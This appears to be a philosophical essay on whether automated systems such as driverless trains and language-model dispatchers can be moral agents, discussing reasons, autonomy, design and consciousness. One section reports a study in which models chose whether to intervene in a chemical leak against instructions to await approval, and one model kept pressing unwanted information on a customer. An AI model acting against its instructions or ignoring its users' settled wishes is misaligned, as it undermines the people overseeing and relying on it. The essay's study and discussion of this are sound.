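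Human drivers also learn from instructors and follow rule books, so learning from others does not by itself prevent a system from responding to moral reasons. But a human driver can also recognize when a rule she was taught would defeat its own purpose. An instructor may tell her always to stop when a passenger pulls the alarm. If the alarm is later pulled in a smoke-filled tunnel, she can work out that the rule was meant to protect passengers and that stopping there would endanger them. A train that copied her instructor could make this exception only if the instructor had once made it.

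### Acting for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser have another argument, made about autonomous weapons, that would apply even to a machine that always did the right thing. They imagine a soldier who hates an ethnic group and joins a just war to kill its members. Although he obeys the rules of war and kills only people he is permitted to kill, they think his conduct is morally objectionable because of his reasons. An autonomous weapon has no hatred, but they argue that it cannot act for good reasons either, because it cannot act for reasons at all.

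A functionalist would dispute the last step, arguing that if a state inside the train represents injury to a person, and the train brakes because of that state, the train may be braking for that reason. Semler allows that machines could in principle act for moral reasons, but thinks existing ones act at most *in accordance with* them. Her main example is ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained partly on people's rankings of its answers. It avoids sexist answers because people ranked them low, and would produce them if people had ranked them high. Semler compares it to a man who avoids a sexist joke only because the women in the room would stop talking to him.

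The comparison is inexact because the man is thinking about how the women will react, whereas a trained model need not represent the people who ranked its answers. The rankings may explain how it acquired its dispositions without being what it responds to now. Upbringing shapes people's moral views in a similar way, and a driver whose parents had praised cruelty might be cruel. Semler replies that children who learn from praise and scolding later become able to reflect critically on moral principles, and she sees no sign that this kind of training gives machines the same ability. Her reply makes critical reflection the important difference, rather than being trained by people.

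Semler also requires an agent to recognise moral reasons *as* moral reasons, which may be too strict. Gudmunsen thinks that a person with no concept of a moral reason could still respond to one, by reliably helping others out of sympathy. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly makes a similar point with Huckleberry Finn, who helps his friend Jim escape from slavery while believing it is wrong to do so. Huck responds to what makes the act right, Jim's humanity, without classifying it as a moral reason.

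If Arpaly is right, a train could brake for a moral reason without having the concept of morality, but it would have to respond to what makes braking right. A network that had learned to brake for high-visibility jackets would usually stop for track workers, but it would also stop for a jacket on a fence post and might hit a worker without one. Engineers can test for this kind of mistake, although a network that passed might still be relying on another feature they had not thought to change.

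Someone could also accept that the train has no moral reasons but deny that this matters, since a person on the track is no worse off if the train stops for the wrong reason. Semler argues that it does matter when the stakes are high, because handing a moral decision to a system that is not a moral agent replaces a moral action with mere behaviour, which is wrong even if the system is accurate. Her argument is less convincing for the braking rule, since engineers already made a moral decision when they chose *H* and *C*. It applies better to a dispatcher that judges unforeseen cases without any human decision about them.

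### How steadily language models track moral features

Language models are the most plausible existing candidates for such a dispatcher because they can discuss almost any moral consideration, but their answers to moral questions are weak evidence that they respond to reasons. Semler describes how Microsoft researchers gave several models a standard test of moral development, on which GPT-4 reportedly reasoned at the level of graduate students. She objects that the models had probably seen similar dilemmas and answers in training. More recent studies instead change the dilemma and measure whether the model's verdict changes.

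Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, came closest to the fact-changing test. They placed nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in three simulated jobs where the model had to choose whether to act or hold back. In the job most like a dispatcher's, the model monitors an industrial plant and detects a chemical leak. An engineer asks it to intervene, but its instructions say to wait for approval. The researchers described five levels of harm, from a contained leak to the poisoning of a nature reserve and a school, worded each level five ways, and ran each of the 25 versions 100 times.

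For eight of the nine models, changing only the wording, which should have made no difference, could shift how often the model took the action by more than 50 percentage points. The largest shift was 99 points, for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so one wording almost always led it to act and another almost never did. A dispatcher this sensitive to wording might stop a train for "a person on the track" but let it continue for "a trespasser on the line".

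The models responded more sensibly to rising stakes. In the chemical case, they intervened more often as the harm grew, except for those that already intervened nearly every time. In another job, the model had to decide whether to recommend a more expensive service to a confused elderly customer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended it in 96% of runs when the extra cost was trivial and in 2% when it would take half her pension. Only five of the 27 combinations of model and job showed substantial reversals as the stakes rose. In one of them, GPT-5.4 recommended the service more often at the highest price than at the next highest.

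Libert and colleagues also tested whether models changed course once new information had settled the dilemma. In the third job, a customer of a financial company asks how it uses personal data. Claude Sonnet 4.6 insisted on giving the details even after the legal team had reported errors in the documents and the customer had said he would rather read the policy online. An automated railway dispatcher would make a similar mistake if it kept a train waiting after a track worker had confirmed that the figure ahead was a dummy. Good performance in one job did not predict good performance in another. Gemini 2.5 Pro's combined score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.99 for the chemical leak and 0.21 for the data question.

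Three scripted jobs are a small sample, and the researchers say their scores should not be used to rank models. Other work suggests that the kind of rewording matters. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) had four models, all from 2025 or earlier, assign blame in 2,939 everyday conflicts from an internet forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Small edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5% of the verdicts. This was hardly more than chance, because verdicts changed 4 to 13% of the time even when the text stayed the same. Retelling the story from another point of view altered 24.3% of the verdicts.

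A change of narrator can be morally relevant. A judge may reasonably trust a neutral account more than one by a person who wants to be excused, so some of these altered verdicts may be defensible. The effect of the instructions is harder to defend. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva changed how they asked for a verdict, such as by requesting the explanation first, the verdicts from two structured versions of the request agreed only 67.6% of the time. A railway that redesigned its dispatcher's report form could change which trains stopped, even if its safety rules stayed the same.

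In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) added irrelevant text to moral questions. The text was pleasant, neutral or unpleasant, such as a description of a picnic or a bad smell. Unpleasant texts made Llama 3.2, a small model, more than 30% less likely to choose the moral action in clear-cut cases. But neutral texts also had a large effect on it, and unpleasant texts lowered that likelihood by only about 10% more than neutral ones did. Much of the effect therefore came from adding any text at all. The much larger GPT-4.1 showed no significant effect on two of the three sets of moral questions, so the 30% figure is a poor guide to what a stronger model would do.

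Shaw and colleagues took the idea from experiments on people, some of which found that the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made them less helpful. People are the standard example of moral agents, so some sensitivity to irrelevant facts cannot disqualify a machine. A shift of 99 points seems far larger than anyone would accept from a human dispatcher. However, Libert and colleagues did not test people on the same scenarios, so there is no direct comparison.

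They offer two explanations for the instability. A model may have a consistent moral policy that the wording of a case partly obscures, or it may have no underlying policy. Their data fit both. On the first explanation, a language-model dispatcher would resemble a driver who recognises the right reasons but is easily distracted. On the second, it would lack the understandable pattern that Fischer and Ravizza require. Engineers could make its decisions steadier by sending it every report in five wordings and following the majority of its answers. This might reveal an underlying policy if one exists, but otherwise the engineers' choice of wordings would determine whether the train stops.

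## Whether a designed system can be autonomous

Engineers choose the values of *H* and *C* that a train uses and the wording of the reports a dispatcher receives. These choices affect what the system does in an emergency, so it is doubtful whether the system's acts are its own. Philosophers generally agree that nobody is responsible for an act unless they have enough autonomy, but railway engineers use "autonomy" to mean something else.

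### Two senses of autonomy

Operational autonomy is the ability to work without human intervention. A grade 4 train has it because it departs, drives and stops with nobody at the controls. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, call this basic machine autonomy, which a self-driving car that can find its own way has and a remote-controlled car lacks. Floridi and Sanders use "autonomy" in a similarly weak sense when they require that a system be able to change its state without an outside prompt.

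Moral autonomy is acting on reasons or principles that are one's own. A driver on a grade 2 line has little operational autonomy, since software does most of the driving. But if a controller orders her to depart with a passenger's coat caught in the door, she can refuse because she thinks departing would be wrong. A grade 4 train might also stay put, but it would do so because engineers decided that its door check should block the command to start.

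An automated train does not choose its destination or decide that safety matters more than punctuality. Gudmunsen observes that self-driving cars also do not choose their destinations or obey traffic law autonomously. A railway can move from grade 2 to grade 4 of automation without changing whose purposes its trains serve.

### Giving oneself principles

On the Kantian view, an autonomous being acts on principles it gives itself by reasoning. *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (Hooker, 2018) argues from this idea that a truly autonomous machine would have to be ethical.

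Hooker counts behaviour as action only if both physical causes and the agent's reasons can explain it. Chemistry and biology fully explain why a mosquito bites. When a man holds his breath to cure his hiccups, his behaviour has neurological causes, but he also has a reason, because he has heard that it works. In Hooker's main example, a household robot doesn't wash the dishes. When its owner asks why, it replies that its joints are rusting and that its mechanic told it to avoid water. If the robot can regularly give coherent reasons like this, Hooker thinks its owner can regard it as an agent, even if she knows its program well enough to predict everything it does.

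Hooker next argues that a reason that justifies an act for one agent must justify it for any agent in the same position. Suppose an automatic dispatcher announces that a train is five minutes away when it is 40, because the lie will keep passengers from crowding the ticket office. If convenience justifies this lie, it justifies any dispatcher's lie that is convenient. But then passengers would stop believing announcements, and the lie would no longer work. Hooker concludes that the dispatcher's reasoning contradicts itself, so it cannot explain the lie, and the lie is therefore not an action. On this view, all genuine actions are ethical, and a machine that always acted autonomously would never do wrong.

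This conclusion depends on what Hooker means by "action". In the ordinary sense, the dispatcher's reason explains its lie. If the lie is still not an action, then people who lie for convenience are not acting either, and it is hard to see how anyone could blame them. Hooker is willing to give up responsibility. He thinks physical and social causes determine what every agent does, so people should encourage good behaviour with education and incentives, and repair machines that behave badly. A machine could therefore be autonomous in Hooker's sense without being a moral agent in the sense that requires responsibility.

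Hooker's principles also give little help in the braking case. One of them forbids an agent from choosing a plan that it must rationally believe conflicts with another agent's ethical plans. Killing someone conflicts with all of that person's plans, so a train that knew a person was ahead would have to brake hard. But if there is only a 5% chance that the object is a person, the train doesn't rationally have to believe that anyone is there. Hooker also accepts a duty to promote welfare, which could settle the case, but only by weighing the possible harms as the braking rule does.

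Hooker thinks engineers can choose a machine's goals and reasons in advance without compromising its autonomy, as long as the reasons are coherent. "After all, nature and society do the same to us", he writes. Much of the dispute about designed systems is over whether this comparison is sound.

### Why current systems may fall short

Formosa and colleagues set a higher standard. Full autonomy requires *authenticity*, which means that an agent's values are its own and do not result from manipulation or oppression. It also requires *competency*, which includes being able to reflect on those values and seeing oneself as entitled to set one's own goals. They argue that current AI systems have neither, because such systems cannot set their own goals, make genuine choices or revise their basic values.

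A driverless train seems to lack all three abilities. It cannot decide that letting passengers find a seat matters more than leaving on time. Its options are also very limited. Formosa and colleagues borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of a man stuck in a pit who can choose only whether to drink a drop of water now or later, which is too small a choice to count as directing his own life. A train that can brake only gently or hard is in a similar position. A human driver may have no more options in the same emergency, but she chose the job and can leave it. She can also ask whether a trespasser's life should count for less than a track worker's, while the train applies its stored value of *H*.

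A language-model dispatcher could at least write out that question, but Formosa and colleagues would not take this as evidence of reflection, just as they do not think a model has self-respect merely because it can produce the words "I respect myself".

One argument against the autonomy of current AI systems is that they are like people whose values come from severely oppressive socialisation. But people with such an upbringing are normally still moral agents, so the argument depends mostly on the further claim, similar to Semler's, that current systems cannot critically revise what their training imposed on them.

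Formosa and colleagues' further claim that current systems lack even basic agency is less convincing. They contrast machine-learning systems, which pursue objectives that people programmed, with a bacterium, which constantly adjusts its behaviour to survive. But the bacterium did not choose survival as its goal and cannot give it up. Unlike a train, it maintains itself, which shows that it is alive but not that it governs itself. Formosa and colleagues do not rule out that future systems could have a limited form of moral agency.

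### List's three conditions for free will

In *Can AI systems have free will?*, Christian List proposes conditions that are easier to meet. A system has free will if it is an intentional agent, has alternative possibilities and has causal control over what it does. He bases these conditions on everyday judgements. A judge, for example, distinguishes a planned crime from harm caused while sleepwalking, without asking whether the criminal could have broken the laws of nature or controlled everything that formed his character. On this account, a machine could have free will even though engineers formed its character.

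**Intentional agency.** The braking rule has states that resemble beliefs and desires, but List would not conclude that it makes choices. He attributes free will to a system only if treating it as a choosing agent explains its behaviour clearly better than the alternatives. A thermostat and a chess computer fail this test because a simple mechanical or mathematical explanation is enough. Train protection and the braking rule fail for the same reason.

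A language-model dispatcher is a better candidate. If it holds a train for passengers from a late connection, nobody could in practice explain the decision by tracing every calculation in its network. But if rewording a report can reverse the decision, explaining it by the dispatcher's goals may not work well either. Whether the dispatcher meets this condition would depend on how consistently its behaviour follows its apparent goals.

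**Alternative possibilities.** A computer running a deterministic program seems to have only one possible next step. List replies that what is possible depends on the level at which people describe the system. Suppose *M* describes the dispatcher as an agent that knows of a late connection and a crowded platform, and wants to keep passengers safe and trains on time. Many detailed states of the computer fit *M*. One of them, *m*₁, may lead it to hold the train, and another, *m*₂, to let the train leave. Both outcomes are possible given *M*, although only one is possible given *m*₁.

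A rolled die seems to have alternative possibilities in the same way. To someone who knows only that it left the cup, it could land on any of six faces, although the exact throw determines which. List can answer that the die has no free will because nobody needs to explain it as an agent. The braking rule lacks free will for the same reason, since comparing *p* × *H* with *C* explains what the train does without any mention of options. Predictability alone would not rule out free will. List always orders a non-alcoholic drink in restaurants, and his friends can predict it, but he still chooses.

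The rest of the railway also limits the dispatcher's options, since it cannot change a route once the interlocking has locked the points.

**Causal control** requires that the agent's intentions make the difference to what it does. The dispatcher meets this criterion if it would not hold the train without intending to help the connecting passengers, and would hold it in other similar circumstances if it had that intention. Engineers could test this by switching off the internal state that seems to work as the intention. The braking rule passes a similar test, because hard braking depends on whether *p* is above 2%. But *p* is already part of the algorithm, so calling it an intention explains nothing more.

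List thinks free will is necessary for moral responsibility but not sufficient. He argues that great apes probably have free will but largely lack the capacity for moral thought. The dispatcher could therefore meet all three conditions for free will and still not be a moral agent. The conditions also don't depend on where the dispatcher's goals came from, though some philosophers think this history matters.

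### The argument from design

In one case from Derk Pereboom's best-known argument about free will, neuroscientists program a man called Plum at the beginning of his life to often reason selfishly, so that he will one day decide to kill someone called White. Years later, Plum thinks it over and kills White. He feels no irresistible urge, and he can generally let moral reasons guide him. Pereboom thinks Plum is not responsible, because his decision results from programming beyond his control. He also thinks it makes no difference whether the scientists programmed Plum a few seconds or 40 years before the killing.

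Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä, whose work Gudmunsen discusses, use the comparison with manipulation to argue that robots cannot be moral agents. Applied to Plum, their argument is:

1. Plum is not responsible, because other people programmed the character from which he acts.
2. Engineers program a machine's character in the same way.
3. A designed machine is therefore not responsible for what it does, whatever capacities it has.

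If this argument is sound, even a dispatcher that could reflect on its values and change them would not be a moral agent, because engineers gave it that ability.

Philosophers such as Harry Frankfurt and Gary Watson reject the first premise because they hold that responsibility depends on what an agent is like, not on how it came to be that way. They would hold Plum responsible if he has the capacities that responsibility normally requires, which many people find hard to accept.

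John Martin Fischer takes a middle position. He thinks an agent is responsible for an act only if the mechanism behind it is the agent's own. He would agree that Plum was not responsible if the scientists had interfered with him as an adult. But he thinks the Plum they programmed from the start is responsible, because that Plum's way of reasoning is his own. A new dispatcher resembles this Plum, since engineers have not overridden any earlier character. A later update that reversed the dispatcher's priorities overnight would be closer to manipulating an adult.

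The usual reply to the argument from design is that people do not choose what forms them either. A human driver did not choose her genes, her parents or the society that taught her right from wrong. If such influences ruled out responsibility, she could not be responsible for anything. Hakli and Mäkelä answer that outside influences are compatible with autonomy as long as an agent's choices come from its own authentic goals. Gudmunsen finds this answer incomplete because it does not explain why goals from genes and upbringing are authentic while goals from engineers are not.

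### Whether another agent is the source of the act

Gudmunsen's explanation is that engineers are agents and genes are not. He builds on Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias's idea of a *causal source*, the earlier factor most reliably connected with an act across different circumstances. A woman's decision to go home is normally the causal source of her going home, because in most circumstances she would get there if she decided to and would not go otherwise. If a kidnapper were determined to take her home whatever she decided, he would be the causal source instead.

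Gudmunsen adds that a causal source outside the agent removes autonomy only if it is another agent's action. He is responding to an objection by Hannah Tierney and David Glick, who imagine a distracted driver crashing at a pothole. The pothole might turn out to be the causal source of the crash, but the driver is still responsible. Under Gudmunsen's condition, an agent is not autonomous in doing something, and cannot be responsible for it, when another agent's action is the causal source, whether or not the other agent intended the result.

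Most people meet this condition in most of what they do. Parents decide to have a child, but chance and biology determine its genes. Upbringing may be the source of some of a person's habits and tastes, but usually not of most of their acts. Gudmunsen also thinks that evolved desires, such as those for food and company, make it harder for anyone else to become the source of what a person does. Someone indoctrinated by a cult from birth might fail the condition so often that she was not responsible in general.

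The condition has the awkward consequence that a person would still be autonomous if an electrical field happened to change her values. Gudmunsen accepts this, but Alfred Mele, another philosopher of free will, thinks the field would undermine her autonomy just as a manipulator would.

Suppose an engineer raises *C* from 0.02 to 0.05 on one train, and lightning corrupts the memory of another so that it stores the same number. Both trains now brake hard less often. Another agent caused the change in only the first train, although neither train had any control over what happened to it.

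Gudmunsen can point out that people make a similar distinction. They do not usually excuse someone merely because he ended up in a bad society by chance, but they might if another person had deliberately arranged his circumstances to make him act badly. This may be because they can then blame someone else. An engineer can likewise answer for an accident and lightning cannot, but this difference does not show that the train struck by lightning governs itself any better than the engineer's train.

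### A train that learned its braking policy

Suppose engineers let a train learn when to brake hard by training it in a simulator. The train loses, say, 1 point if it brakes gently and hits a person, and 0.02 points whenever it brakes hard. After millions of simulated approaches, it brakes hard when the chance that a person is on the track is above about 2%, a threshold that no engineer wrote into the software.

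To find the causal source, the engineers repeat the training with different random starting weights, and the threshold hardly changes. They then raise the penalty for hard braking to 0.05, and the threshold rises to about 5%. With the new penalty, the train brakes gently instead of hard for an object with a 3% chance of being a person. Changing the starting weights did not affect how it braked for that object. This suggests that the engineers' choice of penalty is the causal source of how the train treats the object.

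Gudmunsen reaches the same conclusion about all current machine-learning systems, because their designers decide how they can learn, what counts as success and which examples they learn from. The conclusion would also apply to a train that learned by copying recordings of drivers, since it would defer to other agents' judgement. A learned policy that surprised the engineers would not change this, because the condition does not require them to have intended it.

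The verdict is less clear when the train estimates a 90% chance that a person is on the track. It would then brake hard under any penalty below 0.9, so the exact penalty hardly matters. The braking depends on the train's own estimate, since the train would brake gently if that estimate fell to 1%. If a woman's decision to go home can be the source of her going home, the train's estimate might be the source of its braking.

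Gudmunsen would probably reply that if the train had not learned to brake for people, the engineers would have changed the training until it did. He argues that designers generally adjust a design to get the same result in different conditions. A designer of golf balls for the Moon, for example, would use a heavier material. But railways retrain or dismiss drivers who do not brake for people, and people do not conclude that the railway is the causal source whenever a driver brakes. The condition needs a clearer rule for comparing a cause inside the agent with an earlier cause outside it.

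It also implies, strangely, that the train would come closest to autonomy where its training had gone wrong. Suppose that in three out of ten training runs, depending on the starting weights, the train learned to slow down for orange signs. Chance might then be the source of this behaviour, and Gudmunsen does not think chance undermines autonomy. But autonomy requires more than the right history. The train would also need to respond to reasons, and slowing down for orange signs is not a response to a reason.

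### Evolved systems

Gudmunsen concludes that design usually undermines autonomy but does not have to. A designer could avoid becoming the causal source by leaving the system's development to natural forces or chance. He thinks that building a machine with the purpose of being autonomous is not enough, because people could still trace its acts to the designer's choices about its parts. He also doubts that choosing desires at random would produce a coherent agent. He finds evolution more promising because it produced human beings.

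Researchers already use a program called Avida to evolve simple digital organisms, which copy themselves with random mutations and compete to reproduce. In one experiment, the organisms evolved the ability to perform a complex logical operation by combining simpler ones. In another, organisms that helped their close relatives out-competed both those that helped everyone and those that helped no one. Gudmunsen does not regard these organisms as autonomous, because researchers chose the problems, the environment and the possible mutations.

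An autonomous version would need a varied and changing environment, and a simulated physics detailed enough for organisms to evolve in ways nobody had planned. The researchers would also have to choose the simulated world at random, because choosing the one most likely to produce brains might again make them the source of what its inhabitants did. Gudmunsen expects cooperation to evolve in most complex worlds, and with it some response to moral reasons. He acknowledges that the organisms' moral capacities would be difficult to apply outside their simulated world.

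A railway would struggle to obtain a safe controller that nobody had designed. An operator could breed thousands of controllers and keep those that hit the fewest simulated people. But Gudmunsen treats dogs, which people bred selectively for many generations, as a borderline case of design, and the controllers would be a clearer case of design because the operator would have set the goal. If nobody selected for safe driving, the evolved controllers would have no particular tendency to drive safely, and a regulator would have no reason to approve them. An operator could perhaps recruit an evolved agent and train it for the job, as it does with people. The agent might then remain autonomous in general even if many of its acts at work came from the rule book.

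### Imposed and internally organised morality

Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, suggests looking at how a system's moral behaviour is organised now rather than at who made it. Lu distinguishes ethics that engineers impose on an AI system from "AI's own ethics", which requires the system to be able to work out moral principles for itself, intend to do what those principles support, and revise them when it finds them inconsistent. A designed system could in principle have all three capacities.

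Lu's examples show how much this excludes. Self-driving cars avoid people because they follow pre-programmed rules, so their behaviour is not evidence of moral intentions. A military drone that learns from rewards and penalties to avoid killing medics has only become better at earning rewards, and has not revised a moral principle. The same is true of the train that learned its braking threshold in a simulator.

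Lu uses two game-playing programs to illustrate the difference between imposed and internally organised abilities. Deep Blue beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching huge numbers of positions and scoring them with functions that people had designed. AlphaGo and its successors learned Go partly or entirely by playing against themselves, and they discovered strategies that professional players studied. Lu thinks observers had good reason to say that AlphaGo understood Go, and that a machine that developed new moral principles could similarly deserve credit for having its own morality.

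The analogy is limited because AlphaGo discovered new ways to win but did not choose winning as its aim. A train might likewise discover a new braking technique that protected both passengers and people on the track, while engineers still decided how much each group mattered. To have its own morality in Lu's sense, the train would also have to consider how much each group should matter.

Suppose the operator sets *H* at 1 for track workers and 0.5 for trespassers. A dispatcher notices that the railway's other rules treat an injury as equally serious whoever suffers it, and concludes that *H* should be 1 for everyone. It applies the same reasoning to a drunk passenger who has fallen from a platform, a case that was not in its training. This would be some evidence of internally organised morality, especially if the training had not rewarded equal treatment. If engineers had trained it to find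 and remove unequal values, imposed ethics would explain its conclusion just as well.

Lu offers these capacities only as a threshold for saying that a system has its own ethics, and leaves open whether such a system would be a moral agent. The dispatcher might qualify if autonomy requires only capacities such as reflection and openness to revision. But if autonomy also requires a psychological sense of freedom, Lu thinks probably no AI system could be a moral agent.

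## Whether moral agency requires consciousness

Lu's psychological sense of freedom would be an experience, and many writers on artificial moral agency think a moral agent must have experiences of some kind. If they are right, a dispatcher that could revise its own moral principles and never caused an avoidable injury would still not be a moral agent unless it had experiences.

The dispute is about phenomenal consciousness, which differs from two other things people often call consciousness. Information in a system is *access conscious* if the system can use it widely, for instance in memory and reasoning. A train's estimate that someone is on the line would be access conscious if it could affect the train's announcements and plans as well as its brakes. *Sentience* usually means the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. A being that saw colours but never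 found anything pleasant or unpleasant would be phenomenally conscious but not sentient.

### Three arguments for requiring consciousness

In *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, Kenneth Einar Himma starts from two conditions that do not mention consciousness. A moral agent must be able to choose its acts freely, and it must know right from wrong. Knowing right from wrong includes having concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible", grasping basic principles such as the one against harming innocent people, and noticing when a principle applies. A dispatcher would have to see, for example, that this principle applies when it is about to send a train towards people working on the track. Himma argues that each of these capacities presupposes consciousness:

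1. A moral agent must be able to deliberate about what to do and to understand right and wrong.
2. Nothing can deliberate or understand without being conscious.
3. Therefore a moral agent must be conscious.

He also thinks it is irrational to praise or censure something that cannot feel pride or shame. He concludes that whether machines can be moral agents depends on whether they can be conscious.

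Much of Himma's argument rests on the claim that conscious reasoning is part of what "deliberation" means. A functionalist could reply that people associate deliberation with consciousness only because every deliberator they have met was conscious. Himma needs a reason to think that unconscious deliberation would lack something that matters morally.

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, offers such a reason. A *philosophical zombie* is an imaginary being that is physically identical to a human and behaves in the same way, but has no experiences. Véliz asks whether a zombie could be a moral agent. It would give to charity, protect some people and betray others, but it would never feel sympathy or guilt. She thinks algorithms are partial zombies, because they make some decisions that people used to make, such as whom to hire, but feel nothing.

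In one of her examples, a woman asks a zombie to stop stepping on her foot because it hurts. The zombie moves its foot. Véliz doubts that it is responding to the woman's reason, since it has never felt pain. Her argument runs as follows:

1. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons, such as the fact that an act would hurt someone.
2. To act for such a reason, an agent must understand what it is to be hurt, and care about it.
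3. Only a being that can feel pleasure and pain can understand this or care about it.
4. Therefore only a sentient being can be a moral agent.

Véliz thinks people rely on remembered feelings when they imagine what an act would do, as when they flinch at the thought of injuring somebody. An agent need not have felt every kind of pain, since someone who has never given birth can still sympathise with a woman in labour. But for a machine that feels nothing, Véliz writes, values are at most "items on a list", perhaps each with a numerical weight.

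This is a fair description of the braking rule, in which *H* is 1 and *C* is 0.02. If an engineer accidentally swapped the two numbers, the train would never again brake hard for anyone, and no part of it would detect the error. A language-model dispatcher might flag the swap, but Véliz would say that it still did not care about the people on the track.

Véliz also argues that a machine without feelings can only follow proxies for moral reasons. A programmer who wanted a robot not to cause suffering might tell it not to make people cry, but vaccinating a child often makes the child cry. People also use proxies when they judge one another's pain by cries and facial expressions. On her view, the difference must be that people know from experience what the cries are a sign of.

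The *organic view*, which Torrance, in *Ethics and consciousness in artificial agents*, sets out, links doing wrong to being wronged. Tollon (2019), in *Moral Encounters of the Artificial Kind*, reads it as making moral patiency a condition of moral agency. In that form, the argument is:

1. Only a sentient being can be wronged.
2. Only a being that can be wronged can do wrong.
3. Therefore only a sentient being can do wrong.

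The organic view adds that computer-controlled systems, however advanced, are unlikely to be sentient, because they lack certain properties of living organisms.

The organic view allows for moral patients that are not moral agents, such as babies, but not for moral agents that are not moral patients, and it is not obvious why. A dispatcher's ability to wrong passengers seems to depend on what it can understand and do. Whether passengers can wrong the dispatcher depends on whether anything can be bad for it. Tollon therefore rejects the claim that moral agents must be moral patients. He thinks some machines are or will soon be moral agents, although it is still speculative whether any machine could be a moral patient. A defender of the organic view could reply that moral reasoning itself depends on feeling, but the view would then rely on an argument like Véliz's.

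### Semler's four capacities

In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) imagines philosophers helping to build a robot that is meant to be a moral agent. The engineers can give it any capacity except phenomenal consciousness. Semler argues that the robot could still have the four capacities that moral agency requires, though she accepts that it would need access consciousness.

Semler argues that the beliefs, desires and intentions behind an action need not feel like anything. A traveller who takes her passport to Zurich believes that Switzerland is a country, but having that belief doesn't feel like anything. Desire is a harder case because some theories define it by pleasure, but Semler prefers theories that define it by how it combines with beliefs to produce action. She also points out that people often drive without being aware of every press of the brake. A defender of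 the consciousness requirement could reply that these drivers are conscious beings acting on habit, so their behaviour is weak evidence about something that has never been conscious.

A moral agent needs concepts such as wrongness and pain. Semler distinguishes knowing what pain feels like from having the concept of pain that people use when they think about others. An agent with only the concept would know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad and that pain changes how people behave. She thinks this is enough for it to know its obligations.

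The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno disagrees, and compares an agent without moral emotions to a blind woman with a device that identifies the light frequency of whatever she touches. She can work out most of what sighted people know about colours, but she cannot grasp the connection between certain colours and feeling calm, because it depends on how the colours look. Rodogno thinks such an agent similarly fails to grasp part of what "wrong" means. Semler replies that the blind woman can learn that blue calms people and even why, and that she still has the concept of red, since nobody grasps any concept completely.

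Véliz says that to be responsive to moral reasons, an agent must feel their pull as well as recognise them and act on them. Semler expects that if people found out someone had made a series of sensible moral decisions without being influenced by any feeling, they would not call that person unresponsive to reasons.

She adds that feelings often mislead people, as when fear or self-interest stops them from doing the right thing. They do, but so does eyesight, and people still depend on it. Her better point is that reasoning and past experience can also lead to the same decisions. A dispatcher could recognize from a description of symptoms that a passenger is injured, without feeling distressed.

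Véliz follows David Hume in thinking that sentiments, and never beliefs alone, move people to act morally. Semler answers that an agent without experiences could still want other people to be well off. It might even have fewer selfish desires than people do, because it would get no pleasure from satisfying them. The disagreement about motivation therefore depends on whether wanting something requires feeling.

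**Moral understanding.** An agent could follow a moral rule book and respond to all the reasons in it without understanding why they are reasons. Semler argues that none of the abilities Hills associates with understanding, such as explaining why an act is wrong, requires feeling.

Some philosophers think psychopaths show that moral agency requires feeling, because psychopaths can tell what other people feel but do not share it. Semler suggests that psychopaths may instead be moral agents who understand morality and behave badly, or that they may fall short of moral agency because they have wider problems governing themselves rationally. In either case, their behaviour would not show that moral agency requires shared feeling.

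### What harm means to something that has never felt any

Those who hold that moral agency requires consciousness can most easily defend that view by appealing to moral understanding. Semler observes, however, that people understand many harms they have not suffered. Someone who has never been a refugee can see why being one matters morally, and people can see why it is wrong to hurt an octopus without being able to imagine its pain. Conversely, having felt some sadness does not enable a person to understand depression. Semler concludes that people do not get their moral understanding by extending their own feelings to others.

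But all the people in these examples have felt something. A man who has never been a refugee has probably been frightened, cold or homesick. Véliz claims that an agent needs *some* acquaintance with pleasure and pain, and examples about people cannot test that. Semler acknowledges that nothing that exists has moral understanding without consciousness, so her claim that something could is partly speculative.

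Semler responds by imagining a zombie that has harmed someone and knows that it did wrong. It can give its reasons, explain why the act was wrong and offer to compensate the victim, but it does not know what being harmed feels like. Semler sees no reason why this one gap should prevent it from being responsible. A defender of Véliz's view could object that the example assumes what is in dispute, because Véliz would deny that a zombie can know it did wrong.

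Semler therefore argues that her opponents have the burden of proof. They must explain why knowing that pain is bad is not enough unless one has felt it, and how having felt pain helps an agent understand morality in general. A dispatcher that broke a promise to hold a connecting train, or always made the same district wait, might act wrongly while causing little or no pain.

A defender could try to meet the first demand with the case of a railway that fits a new door alarm whose pitch is agonising for some passengers. An engineer who hears it winces and has it changed. A dispatcher without experiences would have to wait for complaints, and even then it would know only that people dislike the sound and move away from it. Its knowledge that the sound is bad would be second-hand, like the belief about meat that Eleanor took from a friend.

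Semler could reply that an engineer with poor hearing would also have to wait for complaints, and that nobody would doubt her moral agency. So how the dispatcher learns about the harm cannot be the problem. It may be more serious if the dispatcher cannot know *why* the sound is bad. The dispatcher lacks the central part of the explanation if agony is bad because of how it feels, but can have the whole explanation if agony is bad because people badly want it to stop. Philosophers disagree about which is right, so the dispute about moral agency is partly about what makes pain bad. Semler could add that ordinary people are moral agents without having a settled view on this.

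### The epistemic challenge

A railway manager who disciplines a driver does not first check that the driver is conscious. According to the *epistemic challenge*, consciousness therefore cannot be a condition of moral agency:

1. People do not know whether others are conscious.
2. If they do not know this, consciousness cannot guide whom they count as moral agents.
3. If consciousness cannot guide whom they count as moral agents, it is not a condition of moral agency.
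4. Therefore moral agency does not require consciousness.

Floridi and Sanders argued similarly against requiring intentional states, and Tollon cites the same difficulty to argue against requiring any inner states. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh adds that people blame one another based on how they appear, and that anyone who often wondered whether other people had minds would seem mad.

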